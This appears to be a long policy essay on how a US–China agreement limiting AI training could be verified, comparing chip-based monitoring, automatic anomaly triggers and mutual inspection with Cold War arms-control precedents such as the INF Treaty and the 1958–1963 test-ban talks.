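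Each device would sign its readings with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone who obtained the key could forge the readings. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Holding the keys would also let a host fake compliance or an inspectorate fake a violation. The usual remedy is to divide a key into shares. American-aligned, Chinese-aligned and nonaligned officials might each hold one, with any two shares enough to authorise a change to the devices. This would reproduce a vote among the three groups, with the nonaligned official breaking the tie.

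The stakes would be higher if the same keys could stop a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses proposals to divide control over the start of training among several parties. It also quotes an assessment of hardware-based remote enforcement as "highly speculative". Washington is unlikely to let a Chinese-aligned official help decide whether an American laboratory may train its next model. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any device that both checks and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

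### Who sets the alarm and decides what it means

The tolerance in a recomputation sets the threshold for an alarm. If it is too wide, forged segments pass, and if it is too narrow, honest ones fail. Suppose developers declare 200 large runs a year and cheat in four of them. Suppose also that the test catches 95 per cent of cheating and wrongly rejects 4.4 per cent of honest runs, the highest rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured. It would raise about 12 alarms a year, almost nine of them over honest runs. A government accused after such an alarm could truthfully reply that most alarms are false.

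The two powers might have respectable reasons to disagree about the threshold. A government that plans to cheat wants a wide tolerance, but so does one that fears false accusations, so its negotiating position reveals little about its intentions. Engineers can calculate how many false alarms each setting would produce, but how many are worth accepting to catch one more cheat depends on how much each government fears a secret lead by the other.

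*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that when a check finds a hash mismatch, the cause might be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the checking software, and the mismatch itself doesn't show which. The check deters cheats less if they know they can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every fault as a violation.

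The inspectors could repeat the failed segment on other machines, which would rule out most random faults. They could then ask for neighbouring segments and interview the engineers. This would be the kind of investigation that stalled at Uiju airfield, but the inspectors would start with better evidence, since a company that had committed to a checkpoint could not claim that it never existed.

### Letting the alarm start the inspection

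A treaty could at least remove the vote on whether to investigate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global monitoring network that would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and measurements that operators volunteer. Anomalous compute use would automatically trigger an inspection, without an accusation from any state. They argue that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the violator has a great-power patron.

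Their reason applies best to smaller countries, which might hesitate to accuse a friend of China or the United States. The two powers would have little trouble accusing each other, but they would benefit from negotiating the trigger in advance, when neither knows whose data centre will set it off. Both governments could accept a rule that, say, ten days of unexplained electricity use opens a site to inspection. They would find it much harder to agree during a dispute over a particular building. An automatic trigger would also have prevented the six tied votes that blocked mobile inspections in North Korea.

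Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers for later work, and most of the bargaining would be over that calibration. The first government embarrassed by a false alarm would probably ask for a less sensitive setting. If a commission could change the setting by majority vote, its members would be deciding whether future inspections happen, though less visibly than if they voted on each one. Requiring unanimity might soon leave the original setting out of date, because chips and training methods change within months.

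A cheat could also learn the trigger and stay just below it. The inspectorate might make random visits or keep part of the formula secret, but a government could then suspect that its rival had chosen the target.

The proposed data have weaknesses too. The host country usually controls its electricity data, and operators could stop volunteering measurements when they had something to hide. The treaty could count missing data as an anomaly, which would discourage switching off sensors, but it still could not force the host to admit inspectors.

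### The test-ban network

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, monitors collect evidence and technical staff analyse it, but the final judgement about an event is left to member governments. The monitoring network is to have 337 facilities, including stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. It developed from an older idea, unmanned seismic stations, which negotiators were already discussing in the 1960s. The treaty is not in force, but the network already sends its data to signatory states.

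This works well when the signal is strong. The network recorded all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, and nobody needed a vote to establish that they had happened. But North Korea wanted the world to know, so these cases show what the sensors can detect and little about how governments respond when a country denies a test.

A faint signal from China is a harder case for relying on instruments. On 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan recorded activity at Lop Nor, the Chinese nuclear test site, 720 kilometres away. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, called it "a singular explosion" and said it was what one would expect from a nuclear test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He accused China of muffling the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method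 called decoupling. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so he did not think their cause could be determined with confidence from that data alone. China called the allegation entirely unfounded and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests.

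The shared data narrowed the dispute to what the station had picked up at Lop Nor that day, since neither Yeaw nor Floyd doubted that it had picked up something. The organisation's public caution also gave other governments a reason not to adopt the American conclusion. But only a visit to Lop Nor could produce much better evidence. Nobody can demand one until the treaty enters into force, and even then the council would have to approve it.

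Meanwhile, on 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the allegations against China. The AI equivalent would be for both powers to stage known violations together on a test cluster and see which ones their instruments detect. They would be more likely to agree about a real anomaly if they had already seen the staged ones together.

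An AI verification network could copy the test-ban rule by sending every alarm, with the measurements behind it, to both governments at once. It would have to be more careful about sending data to all members, because electricity and network records can reveal commercial secrets and the location of targets. It would also lack the test-ban network's greatest advantage, which is that shock waves cross borders, so a station in Kazakhstan can monitor a site in China without Beijing's cooperation. The traffic between the chips in a data centre stays inside the building, and the host can cut the cable to the instrument that records it.

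## The case for mutual inspection without third states

In July 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Neither team answered to an international body, and each government decided for itself whether the other was keeping their agreement. An AI agreement could work the same way, with the United States and China inspecting each other's data centres without a commission of third states.

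The main attraction of mutual inspection is that a government believes its own inspectors. A balanced commission gives Beijing a friendly member on the inspection team, and a professional inspectorate promises impartiality, but under mutual inspection Beijing's own employees write the reports. No vote can block those reports, and nobody has to find nonaligned states that both powers accept.

### Votkinsk and Magna

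The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by May 1991, including 1,846 Soviet missiles. Each side first declared where its missiles were. The other then had 60 days to check the list on site, at 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. This gave both governments an agreed inventory, which the inspectors at Uiju airfield had lacked.

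After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and fewer later. The inspecting side announced its team's arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors wrote a factual report, to which the host could add comments. Neither team could say whether anyone had broken the treaty, because the governments kept that judgement for themselves.

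The factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, was a harder problem. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that left the factory in a similar canister and railway wagon. The clearest difference was that the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 American inspectors could therefore monitor the gates around the clock, for as long as 13 years. They could not enter the factory, but they could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, X-ray the missile canisters and have one opened eight times a year. The United States had no comparable factory, so in return it let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its own banned missiles.

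The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the worst dispute at Votkinsk. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the way the Americans stored its data. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a wagon carrying a missile. The Americans watched the wagon until 9 March, when the Soviet side took it away. Two more wagons left unscanned the same day. The US Secretary of State protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to the factory. After five days of talks they agreed on new procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, as the Federation of American Scientists also recounts.

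The two governments settled this quickly without a third party. But the Soviet hosts had been able to withhold an inspection that the Americans believed the treaty entitled them to, as the hosts at Uiju had. Unlike at Uiju, both governments in 1990 wanted the inspections to continue. For AI, the two powers could avoid some of these quarrels by developing the equipment together beforehand. Shih and colleagues discuss mutually trusted research on verification for US–China agreements.

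Mutual inspection can also start quickly. President Reagan ordered the creation of an American inspection agency on 15 January 1988, and its teams were at work in the Soviet Union less than six months later. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) reports early estimates that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The agency could draw on military officers who knew the missiles and spoke Russian. An AI agency would have to borrow many of its experts from AI companies, and they would then be inspecting their employers' rivals.

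### How two governments settle an accusation

The INF Treaty sent disputes to a Special Verification Commission, which had only the two parties as members and met whenever either asked (treaty text in Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). Other treaties between Washington and Moscow had similar joint bodies. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) compares three accusations and finds that the outcome depended mostly on how much both governments wanted to keep the agreement.

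The first concerned a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty allowed such early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The United States raised the matter in the joint body in 1983, and the Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in 1989, when he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons that the US Senate might otherwise have rejected. The Soviet Union had meanwhile complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, but it achieved nothing. A commission of third states might have upheld both complaints, but with only two parties, only the one with more leverage had its complaint answered.

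In 2007 Russia tested a version of an existing missile with several warheads instead of one, which the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) appeared to forbid. The United States chose not to object. The treaty's joint body agreed that Russia could treat the missile as a new type if its container carried a red-painted box. This let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. Such flexibility can save a treaty that strict enforcement would wreck. But if Washington and Beijing made a similar private exception for a training run, other countries that relied on the limit would have no say.

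The third accusation came in 2014, when the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729, which Washington had concluded could fly farther than 500 kilometres. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. Washington showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. Russia denied the charge and made several of its own. The United States withdrew over the accusation, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Countries without access to the evidence had to choose which government to believe. A balanced commission might not have helped them much, because Washington would probably have withheld the same evidence from a body that included states friendly to Russia.

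Withdrawal is simple in a two-party treaty because neither party remains bound once the other leaves. This avoids a problem raised in the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, that one party may leave an agreement and build what it likes while its former partners remain bound. The paper also warns that a party may stay in and cheat secretly, and that risk applies to mutual inspection as much as to any other design.

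The INF precedent makes mutual inspection look more promising for AI than it is, for two reasons. First, American negotiators had proposed on-site inspections for more than 30 years before Moscow accepted them on this scale, and most experts think better relations produced the treaty, not the reverse, as Podvig and Woolf note. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of incidents. Second, Washington and Moscow designed their treaties to withstand a significant violation and still leave time to respond. They spent six years in talks over one disputed radar, but if a few months' secret lead in AI could be decisive, an injured government would have much less time.

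### What the treaty counts show

Two-party treaties normally use mutual inspection. In the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of bilateral cases, while international institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of multilateral ones. If all 99 mechanisms in the database are either bilateral or multilateral, these percentages imply that institutions supplied the inspectors for 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. Even among multilateral mechanisms, then, slightly more than half did not use institutional inspectors.

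The difference between the two groups is too large to dismiss as chance, and it has a practical explanation. If every state inspects every other, n states need n(n − 1)/2 bilateral arrangements, which is one for two states, 45 for ten, and 1,225 for fifty. An organisation with its own inspectors replaces all of them.

But the counts are a poor guide to which design works, because a right that nobody used may count as much as years of monitoring at Votkinsk. The 99 mechanisms are also far from independent, since they come from only 33 treaties and negotiators often copied earlier texts. The data leave out agreements that failed because the parties could not settle on inspectors. They also begin in 1959, so they omit the Korean and Indochina commissions, the main precedents for bloc balance.

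Andersson Sundén and colleagues produced the figures during a two-day research event and do not treat them as support for mutual inspection of AI. They expect an AI treaty to be multilateral, consider bilateral exchanges insufficient, and argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

### Satellites and spies in place of a body

The two powers could also do without inspectors. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests had none, and the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence), as Belfield notes. Governments cooperated to make such monitoring work. The INF Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding banned missiles from them. For up to three years, either side could also ask to view a base for long-range mobile missiles from above,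 and the host then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and display the missiles. All ten promises of non-interference that Andersson Sundén and colleagues found were in bilateral treaties.

For AI, satellites would be most useful for finding undeclared sites, which inspectors cannot visit until someone suspects they exist. Baker and colleagues suggest using infrared images, because computing gives off heat, and information from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment. The two powers could help by promising not to disguise cooling plants or build large data centres underground.

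Satellite images cannot show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or running an old one. To learn that from outside, a government would probably have to break into the developer's network or recruit its staff. The United States and China might promise not to blind each other's satellites, but neither would promise to leave its companies' networks open to the other's hackers. So national technical means might replace a body that only counted large data centres, but not one that checked training runs.

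### From missile factories to data centres

The missile rules suit chips better than they suit computations. Resident inspectors could watch the racks that enter and leave a data centre, much as American inspectors watched wagons at Votkinsk. They would have more to search, because a missile stage needs a large vehicle but a few chips fit in a bag. Physical searches would also miss the most valuable product of a training run, the model's weights, if someone sent them out over a network.

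Short-notice visits would also catch less than they do at missile bases, because a base takes a long time to clear but a training run may be over in three months. If China has 20 large sites, one of them hosts a forbidden 90-day run, and American inspectors make 20 random visits a year, the chance of a visit to the right site during the run is only about 22 per cent. In the earlier model, mutual restraint required a 50 per cent chance of detection even under the mildest assumptions. Permanent teams would do better, but with 30 people at each of 20 sites, each country would need 600, not counting replacements. The host would also have to preserve every log from the moment the inspectors named a site, just as hosts of missile inspections had to keep the missiles in place.

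Mutual inspection would expose companies' secrets directly to their main rival. The INF negotiators had an easier task, because both countries were scrapping the missiles they opened to inspection. Even so, they kept inspectors out of the Votkinsk factory, which was still making modern weapons. Washington also gave its inspection agency a deputy director for counterintelligence chosen by the FBI. AI inspections would involve chips and training methods still in commercial use. Since American developers are slightly ahead, equal access would probably teach China more than it taught the United States. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. A balanced commission offers only modest extra protection. Its Chinese-aligned members would not work for Beijing, as Chinese inspectors would, but they could still pass on what they learned.

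### Chips and data centres in third countries

The United States and China do not control everything that an AI agreement would need to check. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Data centres in South-East Asia rent computing power to Chinese companies, and American companies run data centres in Europe and the Gulf. A promise between Washington and Beijing cannot give inspectors access to these places.

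The INF Treaty faced a smaller version of this problem, because both powers kept missiles on their allies' territory. Soviet inspectors needed access to bases in five West European countries, so the United States signed a separate agreement with those countries three days after the treaty. According to Richter, that agreement let the hosts escort the inspectors, approve their flights and in some cases reject individual inspectors, but gave the hosts no rights under the INF Treaty itself. A two-party treaty can therefore provide for inspections in third countries without giving those countries seats.

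But the missiles at those bases belonged to the two parties, and the hosts were their allies. Taiwan's chip factories belong to Taiwanese companies, and Malaysia doesn't have to do what either power asks. A Dutch government that restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China would hesitate to let Chinese officials inspect the factory that builds them. Even in 1987, third countries' own weapons complicated the negotiations. Moscow wanted a multilateral treaty that would also cover West German missiles, and Washington refused. The deal became possible only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl said that West Germany would destroy those missiles itself, outside the treaty's inspections.

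### A bilateral core

Defenders of mutual inspection can reply that the two powers should start alone and let others join later. They could first exchange inventories of the chips on their own territory, which requires nobody else's permission. They could then negotiate access to overseas data centres, following the 1987 agreement with the host countries, and offer membership after that. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* also expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years, rather than a single bilateral arms-control treaty. It notes that Beijing lacks an agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks, while the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete. Each power would therefore have to build its own inspectorate before it could inspect the other.

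A bilateral agreement might not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect that a coalition led by both powers could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that held out. This is plausible for countries that mainly want access to AI, but less certain for a country that hopes to overtake the two leaders while they hold back.

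After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia in carrying out the INF Treaty, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Because the three newcomers had inherited missile sites, their participation is weak evidence of whether outsiders would accept rules that two rivals had written without them.

Later members would also have to decide who inspected them. If every member inspected every other, there would soon be too many arrangements to manage. Having only Americans and Chinese do the inspecting would keep the system simple, but the other members would have to open their sites without being able to check either power themselves. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could refuse such terms more easily than most, because the two powers would need their help to track new chips. In return for that help, the three could ask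 for inspectors of their own.

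## Whether balance wins acceptance: the nuclear test-ban talks, 1958–1963

American, British and Soviet diplomats tried to design a body that would inspect the superpowers themselves, which the truce commissions in Korea and Indochina never did. They met 353 times in Geneva between October 1958 and January 1962 to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and for almost all of that time they assumed that an international organisation would verify compliance. By April 1961 the West had offered the Soviet camp as many seats on the governing commission as it would have itself. The Soviet Union still would not sign, so the talks did not reach even the lowest grade of acceptance. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the claim that balance wins consent.

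### An inspectorate for the superpowers

Scientists from both camps had agreed in August 1958 on how to detect tests. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes the scientists' plan for 160 to 170 control posts on land, ten on ships, and flights to collect radioactive debris. This network would probably identify explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they look much like earthquakes on a seismograph. The scientists expected 20 to 100 underground events of five kilotons or more to remain unexplained each year, and only a visit to the site could identify them.

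In January 1959 the United States told the conference that its latest tests showed identification was much harder. The estimate for the same network rose to 1,500 unexplained events a year. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection groups (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966).

The two sides initially disagreed about who should staff the posts. The West wanted international crews of about 40 at each post, plus some 20 local support staff. That came to roughly 10,000 people on land alone, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. The Soviet Union wanted each host country to run its own posts, with one or two foreign "controllers" watching. It also wanted every important decision to require the consent of all three nuclear powers. Tsarapkin often said that under the Soviet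 plan each side would control the other.

They also argued over seats. The first plan was for a commission of seven, with the three nuclear powers as permanent members. For the other four seats, the West proposed one ally from each camp and two neutrals, which would have given it a 3–2 lead over the Soviet side. Moscow proposed one Western ally, two of its own and one neutral, for a 3–3 tie with the neutral holding the deciding vote. In March 1961 the West accepted equal seats for the two sides in a larger commission, and it wrote this into the draft treaty it presented on 18 April. The United Nations' *Letter dated 3 June 1961 from the Permanent Representatives* (1961) reproduces the draft, which divided the organisation as follows.

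| Part of the organisation | Soviet side | Western side | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control commission (11 seats) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Deputy administrators (5) | 2, approved by Moscow | 2, approved by London and Washington | 1 first deputy, of any nationality, approved by all three powers |
| Headquarters staff | One third | One third | One third |
| Scientific staff at posts in the three nuclear powers | One third | One third | One third |
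| Inspection teams in the Soviet Union | None | All | None |
| Inspection teams in the United States and Britain | All | None | None |

A single administrator would run all this for a three-year term. The commission would usually decide by simple majority, so if the camps opposed each other and everyone voted, either camp would need two of the three unaligned states. Staff could not take instructions from governments. The draft combined a balanced commission and an international staff with mutual inspection in the field. The host could send observers but had no inspectors of its own.

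All three nuclear powers had to approve the administrator. Moscow could reject any candidate it distrusted, but it would have had no easy way to remove one who later turned against it.

### One administrator or three

Tsarapkin withdrew Soviet consent to the single administrator on 21 March 1961, the day the conference resumed after a three-month break. He asked instead for a three-member council, like the troika Khrushchev wanted at the UN. The council would have to act unanimously, so its Soviet member could stop any inspection.

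Three days later Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, cabled home that Moscow had made this demand before hearing any of the new Western proposals. His cable, *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, offered five explanations in an analysis he called "purely speculative". Moscow might want the United States to break off the talks and take the blame. It might be playing for time, or for concessions on the number of inspections. It might be looking for an excuse to end the talks and move the subject into negotiations on general disarmament, though Dean thought this unlikely. It might fear that a single administrator would set a precedent for those negotiations, in which case it could still accept one for the test ban alone. Or it might have no settled plan and feel uncomfortable accepting one administrator while it was demanding three UN Secretaries-General.

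Dean planned to answer that equal seats on the commission already gave the Russians enough protection. This was a weak answer, because Moscow objected to the daily decisions Hammarskjöld made as UN Secretary-General, and a balanced commission would still have left such decisions to the administrator.

By late April, Washington had become more suspicious. In a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded that Moscow wanted to avoid a prompt agreement. Neither side had tested since November 1958, although no one was verifying the pause. As long as the talks continued, the Soviet Union had a pause in American testing without admitting inspectors. McCloy noted the argument that a plan to resume testing might be the only way to get an agreement, because otherwise Moscow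 would see no need to accept controls.

### Grievance or pretext

Moscow attributed its demand to the Congo crisis. According to TIME, Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna that June that the demand was a response to the UN's conduct there and was not negotiable. Tsarapkin said his government was "never again going to be caught with a neutral".

The dates support this account. *Nuclear Test*, a speech Menzies (1961) gave as Australian prime minister, quotes Tsarapkin as saying in February 1960 that the neutral countries could always supply "a really neutral person" for the job. Tsarapkin said much the same in June, and the UN did not go into the Congo until July. Moscow also applied the three-part formula to the UN and to talks on Laos, so it had not invented the formula to wreck the test ban.

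Offering to weaken the administrator did not bring the two sides closer, which suggests that the administrator was not the real obstacle. On 28 and 30 August the West offered to let the commission dismiss the administrator by majority vote and to fill half of each inspection team with citizens of uncommitted countries. The Soviet Union replied on 30 August by announcing that it would resume testing. Menzies argued that four explosions within six days must have taken long preparation. If so, the Soviet Union had been getting ready to test while it objected to the administrator. Menzies firmly supported the West and had a motive to make this argument, but a test series does need months of work.

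The offer was also less generous than it sounded. Menzies describes the vote needed for dismissal as a simple majority, which is six of eleven, but Dean put it at seven when he repeated the offer in March 1962. At seven, the four Soviet-side members would have needed all three unaligned votes, so one unaligned government could have kept an administrator in office against Moscow's wishes.

At that meeting Dean also offered to ban every underground test, including small ones that the April draft had exempted. He suggested perhaps only three inspections a year in a large zone covering the Soviet heartland, where earthquakes are rare. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* records Tsarapkin's reply that any international control was now "completely unacceptable". Tsarapkin said that inspectors might be spies and that each country's own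 instruments were good enough, and he did not ask for three administrators.

The Soviet objection changed each time the West answered it, so Moscow probably had another reason for refusing, which by 1962 seems to have been secrecy. Soviet officials had already said in Vienna that no inspection could be free of espionage while states kept their armed forces, and no arrangement of seats would have met that objection. The grievance over the Congo still looks genuine. It may explain why Moscow chose to demand three administrators in March 1961, but its wish to test and to keep foreigners out better explains why no later offer succeeded. This explanation cannot be certain, because the West never offered three administrators. Doing so would have shown whether Moscow wanted full balance or no inspections, but it would also have given the Soviet Union a veto over every inspection.

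### Neutral scientists

In March 1962 the talks moved to a new committee of eighteen nations, eight of which belonged to neither camp. On 16 April those eight, including India, Sweden, Brazil and Nigeria, proposed a compromise, according to a United Nations report on the committee's work. An international body of scientists would study the evidence on suspicious events and could inspect a site if the country concerned invited it.

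The proposal went about as far as anyone could towards solving the problem through the choice of inspectors, since scientists from outside both camps would do the work. But it left open whether a country had to invite them. According to Clemens and Griffiths, Washington read it as making an invitation practically compulsory, while Moscow read it as leaving the host free to refuse. Both governments could therefore praise the plan while still disagreeing about access, although the dispute was now over whether an invitation was compulsory rather than who would be on the teams.

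### Unmanned stations

Some scientists hoped to replace foreign staff with machines. In March 1959 an American panel proposed supplementing the manned posts with unmanned seismic stations, spaced 170 kilometres apart in earthquake-prone regions. It calculated that these stations would help identify about 98 per cent of events inside the network, down to one kiloton. By 1962 people were calling similar devices "black boxes".

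At that spacing each station covers about 29,000 square kilometres, so a region of a million square kilometres would need around 35. Sealed boxes are easier to accept than resident foreigners because they cannot recruit agents or spy on a missile base. But if such a network recorded 1,000 events a year and identified 98 per cent of them, the other 20 would still need an explanation, and someone would have to investigate them on site.

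### How many visits a year

The most productive idea in the talks was to replace votes on inspections with a fixed quota. In April 1959 the Soviet Union said it would give up its veto over inspections if the parties agreed on their number in advance. Each side could then use its inspections as it chose, and the host would know the maximum it would have to accept. A council of three administrators that had to act unanimously would have undone this bargain, since the Soviet member could have blocked inspections within the quota too.

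The remaining dispute was over the number of inspection visits. In July 1960 the West asked for 20 a year and Moscow offered three. In March 1961 the West proposed a sliding scale of 12 to 20, depending on how many suspicious events occurred. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the American bombs, resisted even this and wanted no upper limit, according to Gullion's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the U.S. Disarmament Administration*. Moscow withdrew its offer of three visits later that year and renewed it in January 1963. The United States came down to ten and then seven, but Moscow stayed at three.

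The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, a student newspaper's editorial of March 1963, argued that the difference between three and seven could not matter much to either country. It matters more than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruments leave 60 events a year unexplained, that five of these are secret tests, and that inspectors choose among the 60 at random. The chance that at least one visit goes to the site of a test is

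| Visits a year | Chance of reaching a test site |
|---|---|
| 3 | 23 per cent |
| 7 | 47 per cent |
| 20 | 88 per cent |

Seven visits come close to the 50 per cent that deterred cheating in the mildest case of the earlier model, but three fall well short. Inspectors would do better than chance because they would pick the most suspicious events, though they might also visit the right place and find no proof. According to a United Nations record of the debate, American delegates said in 1962 that they had never expected perfect control. But an American president also needed the Senate's consent, and sceptical senators could have made the same calculation.

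But for a government worried about spies, the difference between three visits and seven is small if the visits go to remote earthquake zones under escort. The Soviet Union might have lost little by accepting seven. It had twice accepted three, and in between had refused all international control, which suggests that its objection to foreign inspectors depended more on the political climate than on anything in the design.

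### A treaty without inspectors

In July 1963 the three governments agreed in Moscow to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each could detect such tests with its own instruments, so the treaty set up no commission, administrator or control posts. It left underground tests legal as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. The preamble, in the National Archives text, lists ending radioactive contamination of the environment as one of its aims.

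The West had offered a treaty of roughly this kind four times since April 1959, and the Soviet Union had refused each time. Detection had improved a little by 1963, but fallout had been just as easy to detect in 1961. That year, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests with no new inspection, and the Soviet Union refused because it allowed underground tests to continue. So removing the inspectors did not win acceptance either until both powers had finished large series of atmospheric tests and been through the Cuban missile crisis.

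Both then moved their testing underground and continued to develop new weapons. The arrangement they could accept without inspectors did much less than the one they had spent years designing.

### What an AI agreement could leave to outside detection

The 1963 treaty worked because the tests that each side could detect from abroad were also the ones that spread fallout, so banning them did some good even though the arms race went on. With AI, the activity that can be detected from abroad may not be the dangerous part, because the danger comes from what developers do inside a data centre, and satellites reveal little about that. A treaty that limited only visible construction would encourage developers to train models in smaller or hidden sites, which would not make the models safer in the way that testing underground contained most of the fallout.

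The public release of a model may be the closest AI equivalent to an atmospheric test. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American engineers can download and test the model the same day, and Chinese engineers can do the same with an American release. The two governments could therefore agree to ban the release of models that help people make biological weapons, for instance, and each could check the other's compliance with its own staff. Like fallout, such a model can harm people in countries that had no part in making it. The agreement would not cover models that a company or an army kept for its own use, which outsiders could learn about only from spies, defectors or inspectors.

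Technical progress may also help verification less in AI than it did in nuclear testing. Better seismometers made it possible to detect ever smaller explosions from abroad. In AI, better methods let a developer reach a given capability with fewer chips, so a training run that needs a huge and conspicuous data centre today might fit into an ordinary one in a few years. An agreement that relied on outside detection would then cover less each year unless the parties kept lowering its limits.

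If the two powers did want inspectors, the Geneva talks suggest some terms to try early. They could add a yearly quota to the nine-seat design's right to demand a visit without a vote. The quota would need to rise with the number of unexplained anomalies, as the Western sliding scale did. They could also agree on how to dismiss the chief inspector before they argued over whom to appoint. Moscow could veto the appointment but still feared whoever it might accept. To address that fear, either power could, for example, have the right to end the chief's term once, with a deputy acceptable to both already in place. This would not let either power block an inspection.

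Such terms are unlikely to be enough for a power that already has what it wants from the other. The Soviet Union had an American pause in nuclear testing for nearly three years without accepting inspections. If American AI developers slowed down on their own, out of concern about their models, Beijing would have less reason to open its data centres in exchange for a slowdown. Washington would likewise have less reason to open its own if Chinese developers slowed down voluntarily.

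## Whether balance causes deadlock: Indochina and the choice of voting rule

Seating rivals together does not by itself cause deadlock. Critics of balance cite the tied votes of the Korean commission, where each camp held two of the four seats. The commission for the 1954 truce in Vietnam also included a Western and a communist government, but nonaligned India chaired it, and the three members decided most questions by majority. It reached findings against each side over the objections of the member friendly to that side. The findings did very little to change how either side behaved.

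### The voting articles of 1954

Canada, India and Poland each had one vote on the commission. Article 41 of the truce, the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954, The World and Japan Database), required the commission to adopt its recommendations by majority vote and gave the chairman the decisive vote if the members were divided. India's casting vote added little to its power as the swing member, since three votes on a yes-or-no question cannot tie unless a member abstains.

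Article 42 required unanimity for violations that might restart the war. It listed two kinds: an army refusing to withdraw to its own zone, and an army entering the other side's zone, waters or airspace. If the members disagreed, Article 43 required them to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the governments that had taken part in the Geneva Conference. Poland could therefore block a joint finding about an invasion, but those governments would still learn that Canada and India believed one had happened.

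Some accounts overstate how far the commission's rules paralysed it. Schreiber, in *The Road to Hell*, a Canadian staff-college paper, writes that most of its decisions needed unanimity, but Article 41 contradicts this. The confusion may come from the inspection teams. According to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, the fixed teams at ports and airfields would do nothing until all their members agreed, by which time the embarrassing incident was over. The truce contains no such rule. It let team members who disagreed submit separate conclusions, but it did not specify how a team should decide whether to investigate. So although the commission voted by majority at headquarters, each member of a field team had something close to a veto over inspections.

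### Troops and refugees, 1954–1955

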